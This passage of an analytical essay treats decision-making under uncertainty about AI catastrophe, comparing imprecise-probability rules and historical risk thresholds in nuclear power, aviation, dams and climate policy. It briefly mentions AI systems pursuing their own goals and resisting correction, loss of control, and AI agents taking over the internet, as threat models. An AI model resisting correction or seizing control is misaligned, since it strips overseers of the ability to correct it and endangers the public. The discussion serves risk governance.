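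If the harm is one million deaths, the decision on the same measure depends far more on the probability estimate. For someone who thinks the probability lies between 1% and 20%, the measure loses $9 billion on average at 1% and gains $10 billion at 20%. It would be a mistake to approve or reject it based on a single figure from somewhere in the middle of that range.

A vague definition of existential catastrophe often has little effect on whether a safety measure is justified. Suppose one person thinks a permanent dictatorship would be 90% as bad as extinction and another thinks it would be 50% as bad. Their break-even probabilities for the $10 billion measure are 1 in 72,000 and 1 in 40,000. If both think the chance of such a dictatorship is around 1%, both will support the measure, even if only one of them would call the dictatorship an existential catastrophe. They can also add up the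 expected savings across extinction, dictatorship and lesser disasters without deciding which of these count as existential.

Definitions matter much more when a legal duty depends on them. If a developer must halt when its model poses a "catastrophic risk", someone has to decide whether a particular outcome qualifies. So a government can decide to act on a vaguely defined danger before it can write a good threshold.

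Choosing a number can make a definition precise, but it can't settle how probable a catastrophe is, because thinking harder doesn't make up for missing information, as Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*. A single probability chosen for convenience would only hide the uncertainty.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can give only a range of probabilities. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Four of the bets are enough to show how the rules differ.

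| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| Sure thing | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Under the worst-case rule (gamma-maximin), a person picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, which here is the sure thing, at 2.35.

Another rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. The tails bet is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet between 40% and two-thirds, and the heads bet above two-thirds. The sure thing is never best, because one of these three bets always has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. E-admissibility therefore forbids only the sure thing, which is the option the worst-case rule requires.

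Maximality is more permissive and rules out an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. None of the other three bets is better than the sure thing at every probability, so maximality allows all four.

The million-death harm has a probability between 1% and 20%. E-admissibility and maximality permit both taking the measure against it and not taking it. The worst-case rule favours taking it, because at 20% the expected loss is $200 billion without the measure and $190 billion with it, including its cost. Someone who follows this rule in effect uses only the most pessimistic probability in the range.

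The worst-case rule gives a lot of power to whoever sets the top of the probability range. If someone claimed to know nothing, so that the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, the rule would justify paying up to $100 billion for the same measure. The other two rules, E-admissibility and maximality, would permit doing nothing. Troffaes doesn't say which rule is best, but notes that E-admissibility and maximality allow fewer options as knowledge improves, while the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

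A range can also represent disagreement within a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a "credal committee", whose members each have their own precise probability. The imprecision is then harmless if all the members would make the same decision. Averaging their figures is simpler but can produce beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose two experts each think that a model's two safeguards fail independently, but one puts each safeguard's chance of failure at a third and the other at two-thirds. Their estimates of the chance that both fail average 28%. But if each safeguard had the average failure rate of one half and they failed independently, the chance would be 25%. The averaged forecast therefore implies a link between the failures that both experts reject.

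Claiming complete ignorance about AI risk also prevents learning. Someone who says the risk is simply unknowable is treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally open, and ordinary evidence won't narrow that range. It is better to start with a wide range that excludes the extremes.

### Objections to acting on an uncertain danger

In 2023 a group of AI researchers signed a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, replied in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to create alarm and that its authors should be more specific about their concerns. He supported reducing the risk but, like the Breakthrough Journal writers, wanted to know how AI could cause extinction.

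His complaint matters in practice because, without knowing how AI would cause the disaster, nobody can say which measure would remove a tenth of the risk. This leaves r unknown, however high p may be. If the $10 billion measure removes only a thousandth of the risk of extinction instead of a tenth, its break-even probability rises from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 800.

People have described some pathways to catastrophe, which partly answers the objection that the risk is too vague to act on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) discusses accidents, misuse (including help with biological weapons), and AI systems that pursue their own goals and resist correction. It cites an experiment in which researchers easily got an AI system for designing medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. That example is specific enough to suggest safeguards.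 Other precautions, such as protecting powerful models from theft, would help against several pathways. The answer is weaker for a gradual loss of control, where it is much less clear what a developer should do differently.

Other critics think the evidence is too weak to support such a large claim. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) cites Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Most people can't check such a claim and have to trust the companies building the technology. The severity of an outcome is also little evidence of its probability, and the article objects to policies that confuse the two.

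It contrasts Amodei's warning with a 1942 investigation by scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They wondered whether an explosion might get hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air lost it, and found that it couldn't. The first atomic test went ahead three years later.

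The example is a good argument for careful analysis, but it also supports Price. The scientists didn't have extraordinary evidence that the atmosphere would ignite, but they couldn't yet rule it out, and the consequences would have been bad enough that they did the calculation before testing the bomb. If they had insisted on strong evidence before investigating, they could never have got it.

The comparison doesn't show what to do if an investigation is inconclusive. Bethe's group could answer their question with known physics, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for advanced AI. Price would still put the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger. His critics can reasonably reply that a prohibition costing trillions of dollars needs much better evidence than a research programme does.

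The same article warns that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small you think the chance is that he's telling the truth, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

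The break-even rule can go wrong in the same way. If we count 10 million billion possible future people as well as those now alive, the $10 billion measure is worth taking at a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. No amount of evidence could show that the chance of extinction from a new technology is below that, so the measure would always pass. A measure to speed up AI would also pass if it had a tiny chance of preventing extinction from another cause.

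Under the mild version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing serious or irreversible environmental damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Stronger versions require people to stop an activity until they can prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version forbids every option, because precautions carry risks of their own. For example, slowing AI might delay new medicines or leave a less careful developer in the lead, and nobody can prove that slowing it would be safe either.

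Price's argument still holds despite these objections if people apply it with some restraint. The break-even figure of 1 in 80,000 counts only people now alive, and some experts' estimates are thousands of times higher, so the case doesn't have to rest on minute probabilities or astronomical numbers. People can avoid the mugging by ignoring any chance below a fixed level, though the level is somewhat arbitrary. To meet Sunstein's objection, they have to count a precaution's own dangers and lost benefits against it. This brings the argument closer to the Rio version, which already calls for cost-effective measures.

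A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editors argued that such talk encouraged nations to race for powerful AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Price replies that people can work on both kinds of risk, that regulators have to deal with both anyway, and that decisions made now may constrain what anyone can do later.

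Swoboda and colleagues examined whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and found the claim largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud. They also cite work showing that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady. This evidence is rather indirect, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

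They concede that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all of them to both problems. The break-even rule can account for this if C includes what the money and staff could otherwise have achieved. The objection then justifies comparing measures, but not ignoring extinction.

### From investigation to a halt

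Price's argument is enough on its own to justify investigating the risk, because research costs little compared with the decisions it informs. A $100 million study with a 2% chance of revealing that a planned $10 billion measure is useless would save $200 million on average, even before counting the chance that it uncovers a real danger. This holds only if the results could change what someone does, so the money should go first to questions whose answers might change the decision.

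The case for a cheap precaution also depends on how much it reduces the risk. If a $100 million precaution removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, it breaks even when the probability of extinction is 1 in 8 million, which is close to Price's ceiling. If it removes only a thousandth, the break-even probability is 1 in 80,000. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction would still accept the precaution on those terms, but they would want some evidence that it reduces the risk as much as its supporters claim.

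Price recommends a community of researchers that works on short-term and long-term risks together, not a halt. Suppose a halt would cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and would cut the risk of extinction in half. It would break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 400, far below Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. But if other countries carried on and the halt removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range. He would then have to narrow his estimate to say whether the halt was worth it.

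The cost of a halt would also include deaths that delayed medical advances would have prevented. A million such deaths would add $1 trillion at the value used here. A halt by careful developers could also increase the risk if it allowed reckless ones to take the lead. In that case, a higher probability of disaster would strengthen the case against the halt. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that enough developers would stop and that someone could verify it.

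## How other fields settled on an acceptable level of risk

Regulators in older fields also had to decide how much danger was too much before they could measure it well. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It notes that several high-risk industries adopted formal limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident had harmed the public.

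American dams are one example. In June 1976 the Teton Dam in Idaho burst while its owner, the federal Bureau of Reclamation, was filling the reservoir for the first time, killing eleven people. Other dams failed in the same decade, including one at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, where 125 people died. Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978, which let the bureau strengthen its dams but contained no figure for tolerable risk.

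By 2003 the bureau was using two figures to decide which dams to repair first. A dam's chance of failing should stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the expected number of deaths below 0.001 a year. For a dam whose collapse would kill 200 people, the second figure is much stricter, because it allows a chance of failing of only 1 in 200,000 a year.

### Nuclear safety goals after Three Mile Island

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American regulators had to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which Congress did not define. For two decades engineers designed reactors to withstand a set of assumed accidents, without estimating the risk that remained. Nobody had a method for estimating it until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

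In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Within two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to consider numerical safety goals, and a presidential commission then told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed a trial scheme that set two levels for each risk: an upper limit, which no plant should exceed, and a lower goal. Plants would also have to make improvements that cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death prevented.

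Industry groups proposed their own numbers. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held two workshops with people from industry, public-interest groups and universities. It published a draft policy on safety goals in 1982 and revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, during which nobody could use the goals to make licensing decisions. NRC staff instead compared the goals with a few past decisions and found them broadly consistent, although the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

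The final policy of 1986 has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective allows a reactor to add an annual risk of death of 1 in 2 million.

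The commission chose 0.1%, rather than the 1% many industry commenters wanted, because it expected that people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. It acknowledged that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant, so it based the figure as much on what would reassure people as on a finding about harm.

The commission also proposed a third number: a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. It did not define a large release, so nobody could say which accidents the limit applied to. Its staff tried for several years to write a definition, but concluded that any version would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commission ended the effort in 1993.

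The goals also left out some important dangers. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring that risk. The final objectives covered deaths but set no limit on contaminated land. The 2011 Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few people, if any. A plant could meet both American objectives and still pose a risk of displacing people on that scale.

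Behrens and Özcan overstate the legal force of the American limits on core damage and large releases when they say operators must demonstrate that they meet them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that its 1986 statement of safety goals was not a regulation, though it influenced later ones. In 1990 the commission called a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 a year a "very useful" benchmark, but thought risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Staff mainly used the goals to judge whether existing rules were strict enough and whether a new safety requirement was worth imposing on old plants.

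It is hard to tell from accidents alone whether American plants meet the benchmark. They have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core meltdown. If each reactor had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of such a record would be 64%. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, although Chernobyl's design would not have passed an American review.

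The commission is still changing its approach. Since 29 April 2026, developers of new reactors have been able to choose a licensing route called Part 53. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes it as giving developers more freedom and requiring more analysis. Applicants who choose it propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what part 53 previews for future rulemakings*.

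### Tolerable and acceptable risk in Britain

Britain's figures for tolerable risk came out of a planning dispute. The public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast, lasted from January 1983 to March 1985 (Statewatch, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*). Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, concluded that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

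The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Layfield had wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, but only 24 organisations and individuals sent comments, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. The inquiry into another reactor, at Hinkley Point, examined the document more closely, and HSE revised it in 1992.

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it more or less as it is.

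Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its upper limit on the risks people already tolerated. Hardly any large group of British workers faced a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, so HSE took that as the most a worker should have to tolerate. It thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered risks broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home. After the Hinkley inquiry, it added a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations, partly because they could meet it.

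When a risk falls between the upper and lower figures, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rock fall, an English court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk. If 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a 1-in-20,000 annual risk of death, a measure that halves this risk would save one life on average over forty years. The operator would have to pay for it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, even though the risk was already below the upper figure.

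Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had trouble limiting the combined risk from all reactors. In 1988 it judged that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it found it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors that would allow, because companies would propose stations one at a time. It instead used a limit for each plant, which allows the total risk to grow with the number of plants. A limit on each AI release would likewise allow the total risk to grow with the number of releases.

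American radiation rules have long set fixed dose limits and imposed a similar duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the duty while keeping the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that reactor designers were "trying to hit a moving target" because nobody could tell them how much shielding was reasonable (Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)). He compared the duty to telling motorists to stay under 55 miles an hour and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable (Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026)).

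Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, objects that companies would lose their incentive to keep up the practices that protected workers and the public. The industry's trade association expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, and the NRC points out that working in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive (KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). This gives companies more reason to limit workers' doses than neighbours' doses, because exposing neighbours to more radiation doesn't slow work at the plant.

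### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Koessler and colleagues trace to American guidance from 1988, came from a short calculation. As aircraft came to depend on complicated systems such as automatic landing, British, European and American regulators could no longer rely on checking faults one at a time. They knew from past records that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and that system failures caused around a tenth of them. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight-hours.

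The accident rate gave regulators a starting point, but the calculation works only if engineers correctly identify which failures are catastrophic. Boeing rated the accidental activation of a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so the strictest standard did not apply. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings caused the system to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed and killed 346 people. Congress tightened the certification process in 2020, and in 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration revised its system-safety rules to put more emphasis on faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

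### How "dangerous" climate change became 2°C, then 1.5°C

Climate negotiators had no comparable cases from which to calculate the risk, and they needed nearly every government to agree. In the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, they agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They did not specify the level, only that it should be reached soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue.

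These conditions can conflict, and governments could disagree about all of them. The vague wording probably made the text easier to sign, since oil exporters and low-lying islands didn't have to agree on what it required. Governments also agreed to keep meeting, report their emissions and review their commitments, so they could argue about a numerical limit later.

The 2°C figure predates the convention. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, though he called his own method of setting a standard deeply unsatisfactory. In a 1990 report, the Stockholm Environment Institute treated 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which it expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to rise rapidly. But it warned that even 1°C might cause extensive damage.

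In 1995, Germany's scientific advisory council on global change took an approach similar to Nordhaus's. It started from the warmest global temperature of the late ice-age period, added half a degree as a margin, and set a ceiling of about 2°C above the pre-industrial level. European environment ministers adopted the figure the following year. It first appeared in a global political deal in 2009, when the Copenhagen Accord attributed it to "the scientific view". Governments formally adopted it in Cancún a year later.

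Small island states had never accepted that 2°C of warming was safe, because rising seas could make some of them uninhabitable with less warming than that. They and many other poor countries campaigned for a 1.5°C limit, and in Cancún they won a promise to review the goal. Scientists and government delegates held formal discussions between 2013 and 2015. Their final report rejected the idea that any warming below 2°C was safe, and recommended staying well below that level. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

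Governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, for a special report on 1.5°C of warming only after they had written that number into the treaty. The report, published in 2018, projected that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. This evidence strengthened the case for the lower number.

Critics have attacked the 2°C climate target on scientific and political grounds. The economist Richard Tol (2007), in *Europe's long-term climate target*, called the arguments for it thin and accused its supporters of citing a narrow selection of studies. Knutti and colleagues (2016), in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, pointed out that no scientific assessment had shown 2°C to be safe, and that science alone could not. Deciding what is dangerous means deciding whose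 losses count and how they compare with the cost of avoiding them.

Resting on a value judgement doesn't make 2°C a bad limit. The NRC's 0.1% and HSE's 1 in 10,000 also rest on value judgements, though both agencies were more open about it. The complaint applies more strongly to politicians who present 2°C as a scientific result, since this lets them avoid explaining to Pacific islanders why it was ever considered.

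In *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014), the political scientist David Victor and the climate scientist Charles Kennel argued on more practical grounds that the goal was effectively unachievable and let governments claim to be acting while they did little. No single government controls the global temperature, so none can be held to the goal. They preferred a set of indicators, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases and the heat stored in the oceans, that people could connect more directly to policy.

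Scientists found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions, or a carbon budget. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that, from the start of 2020, people could emit another 500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, that would last 12.5 years. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, the budget was 1,150 billion tonnes, or about 29 years of emissions at the same rate.

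Governments agreed on a temperature limit in Paris but not on how sure they wanted to be of staying below it, and the budget depends on both. A budget that gives a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C leaves a one-in-three chance of exceeding it, while nuclear regulators argue about risks of 1 in 10,000. Governments also did not divide the budget among themselves. Instead, each country writes its own pledge, and no one can penalise it for missing its target or for leaving the agreement, which the United States has done twice.

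Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2024 than in 1992. The year 2024 was also the first to average more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, although the Paris goal refers to a longer-term average. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 emissions gap report projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. Projections were 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

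Nobody can say how much of that improvement the targets caused. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, partly because governments with climate policies had subsidised them, but some of the fall in prices would have happened anyway. The targets have had their clearest effects in court. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, relying on reductions that scientists had linked to the 2°C goal. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary goal. The targets have given citizens and judges a standard to hold governments to, but emissions have still exceeded the limits the targets imply.

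### Accepting a risk or choosing an option

The engineer Chauncey Starr set out the theory behind HSE's practice of looking at the risks people already run. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he argued that society reaches a rough balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so an analyst can infer people's preferences from accident statistics. This approach is known as revealed preferences. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated money value of various activities. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody else imposes them. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

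In the later NRC debate, Starr proposed an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death per person and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He expected the gap to absorb errors in the estimates. He also thought that companies would often want more safety than the public did, to protect their own plants, but he wanted the regulator to cover the cases where they wouldn't, such as building a strong containment to protect people living nearby.

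The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that past behaviour shows what people want. Workers may take a dangerous job because they have no better offer, and consumers may know little about the products they buy. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 people in Oregon about the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies, including nuclear power, cars and alcohol. The participants thought most of these activities and technologies were riskier than they should be. The sample was too small and local to establish what a nation wants, but the result undermines the assumption that people approve of existing risks.

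They made a deeper objection in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, written with Sarah Lichtenstein and other colleagues. They argued that people accept options, each of which has its own level of risk, costs and benefits. A patient may reasonably agree to an operation with a 1-in-100 chance of death if the disease is more dangerous. Once a safer treatment becomes available, the same operation is no longer acceptable, although its risk hasn't changed. So no single number can define acceptable risk in every situation.

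The British scheme partly meets this objection. Below the upper limit, the duty to reduce risk makes operators compare their options. But the limit still matters, because without one a developer could justify almost any risk to the public by claiming a large enough benefit. The argument of *Acceptable Risk* also depends on who draws up the list of options. If an AI company compares only two options, releasing a model now or abandoning it, release may look reasonable even though a slower or more restricted release might be better than either.

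### When one accident could kill many people

Limits on individual risk can miss the size of a disaster. Whether ten people or ten million live around a plant, each of them may face the same 1-in-a-million chance of death. Regulators therefore also use limits on societal risk, which become stricter as the possible death toll rises. A common form is:

F(n) < k / n²

The Dutch government applied the rule F(n) ≤ k/n² to hazardous installations, where F(n) is the annual frequency of accidents that kill n or more people and k is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. It set k at 0.001. Because n is squared, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This is stricter than keeping expected deaths constant, which would require it to be only ten times rarer.

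| Deaths (n or more) | Highest annual frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²¹ |

The Dutch later turned the line from a limit into a reference value, which local authorities may exceed if they justify it. The value of k also differs greatly between countries. HSE's 1988 figure of one considerable accident in 10,000 years referred to accidents that might kill 100 to 1,000 people. Dividing that frequency evenly among twenty reactors would allow each one such accident in 200,000 years, which is fifty times the Dutch frequency for 100 deaths. The comparison is rough because HSE included cancer deaths that occur decades later, but the two countries clearly did not arrive at a shared natural limit.

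The formula is useful for accidents on the scale of a chemical plant, but for a billion deaths it sets a limit of 10⁻²¹ a year, or one event in about 70 billion times the age of the universe. No assessment could demonstrate this, because the chance of a mistake in the assessment itself would be far greater. Dividing by the number of deaths rather than its square would only raise the limit to 10⁻¹² a year, which is equally impossible to demonstrate. Applied literally, the rule would forbid any activity that could conceivably lead to a billion deaths, including much ordinary biology and diplomacy.

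### The collider precedent

Physicists faced nearly this problem in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people worried that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same and destroy the Earth. Two groups of physicists who examined the danger had theoretical reasons to consider it practically impossible. They also used a natural experiment, since cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

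The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) criticised how the two groups used this evidence to reassure people. One group's main bound put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million, and its members considered that comfortably safe. With six billion people alive, that bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. These are upper bounds, so the actual risk could have been zero, but nobody would approve an ordinary physics experiment on the grounds that it would probably kill no more than 120 people.

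Kent then compared the bounds with policy on radiation hazards. He found that consistency with that policy would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even with generous assumptions and no weight on future generations. Price's "very crude upper bound" for AI, 1 in 10 million, is a hundred million times higher. Kent thought one could make a respectable case for a limit much lower than 10⁻¹⁵ after allowing for future lives and people's aversion to disaster.

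Kent's demand is open to the same objection as the Dutch formula, since cosmic-ray data can't establish such a bound without theoretical arguments, which the collider's defenders had and eventually relied on. His advice about procedure doesn't depend on the exact number. He wanted people to agree on acceptable bounds, and find out whether anyone could guarantee them, well before an experiment. He also wanted them to involve experts with no stake in the project. At Brookhaven, physicists assessed the danger when the collider was almost ready, and nobody argued seriously about how small the risk had to be until afterwards.

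### How far the comparison with AI holds

The collider resembles advanced AI more closely than a power station does, because the feared accident would affect everyone and nobody could learn from it. But the physicists could rely on a tested theory and evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, while AI developers have no comparable theory or evidence. A risk threshold may also tempt developers to produce artificially low estimates to pass, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

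Nuclear engineers can also estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. They struggle to do this when an operator misunderstands what the plant is doing, as at Three Mile Island, because such errors are too rare and varied for good statistics. HSE judged that good design could keep human factors from increasing the risk of large releases more than tenfold. No one can yet set a similar limit on how much a new AI model's unexpected behavior could increase risk. Misuse makes the risk even harder to estimate because terrorists look for any weakness that remains in the safeguards. The NRC excluded sabotage from its goals because it had no way to measure the risk, but a limit on AI risk that excluded deliberate misuse would leave out one of the main dangers.

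In older fields, accidents also did much to persuade people to accept safety limits. Three Mile Island was a severe warning that caused no immediate deaths, and the failure of one dam led to repairs on others. AI might provide similar warnings, since a cyberattack or a failed attempt to make a weapon could be serious but recoverable. But if the first major failure were a permanent loss of control, there might be no chance to correct the limit afterward. Regulators would then have to set it beforehand, without the evidence from accidents that usually persuades people to accept one.

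Another problem is that these processes were slow. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to issue a final safety goal policy, and the reactors it regulated changed little in that time. Climate negotiators took 23 years to turn the word "dangerous" into a figure of 1.5°C. AI developers now release new frontier models within months of the previous ones, so a two-year trial of a safety goal could end after the models it was designed for had gone out of use.

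Behrens and Özcan concede that no other sector shares all of AI's key features, but they think AI can borrow the division of labour. In the industries they studied, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard. That arrangement doesn't require an accident record to begin with, though it does require some evidence that a company could produce. (Who might do the government's part for AI is a separate problem.)

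The older numbers are harder to apply to AI, even for limited harms. Under the Dutch constant, the chance of an accident that kills 50 people, roughly the figure in California's AI law, would have to be below 1 in 2.5 million per year. A chemical company can sometimes support such a claim with data on tanks and valves, but an AI company can't with current methods. It would first have to translate the tolerated risk into something it can test, such as a limit on what a model can do.

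## How a collective process could set thresholds for AI

Someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate before engineers can turn that limit into a test. No single body has the authority to decide for everyone. Societies usually set such limits through a collective process involving experts, companies, regulators, legislatures, courts and public pressure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that discussion of such limits has hardly begun for AI, and that this lets developers announce thresholds nobody can verify while seeming to meet established safety standards.

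A more deliberate process would have to settle five things:

1. who takes part;
2. what question they answer;
3. how to combine their answers;
4. what makes the result binding;
5. how to revise it.

### Who takes part

The best evidence on whom experts would trust to set thresholds comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the University of Oxford. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 126 and 128 people answered each question about who should set thresholds.

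| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The first of these had the lowest score of all 98 statements. Panels were the only option with clear support, but the statement described them broadly, as including governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others. Someone could agree with it without deciding how many seats each group should get or how the panel should vote.

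The experts also rated six groups that might advise whoever sets the thresholds. Academic and research institutions came first at 1.43, followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The public came last at 0.66. The experts did want to hear from the public, but less than from AI companies, even though they were very unwilling to let companies set the thresholds. Some warned that people without technical knowledge might have little useful to say.

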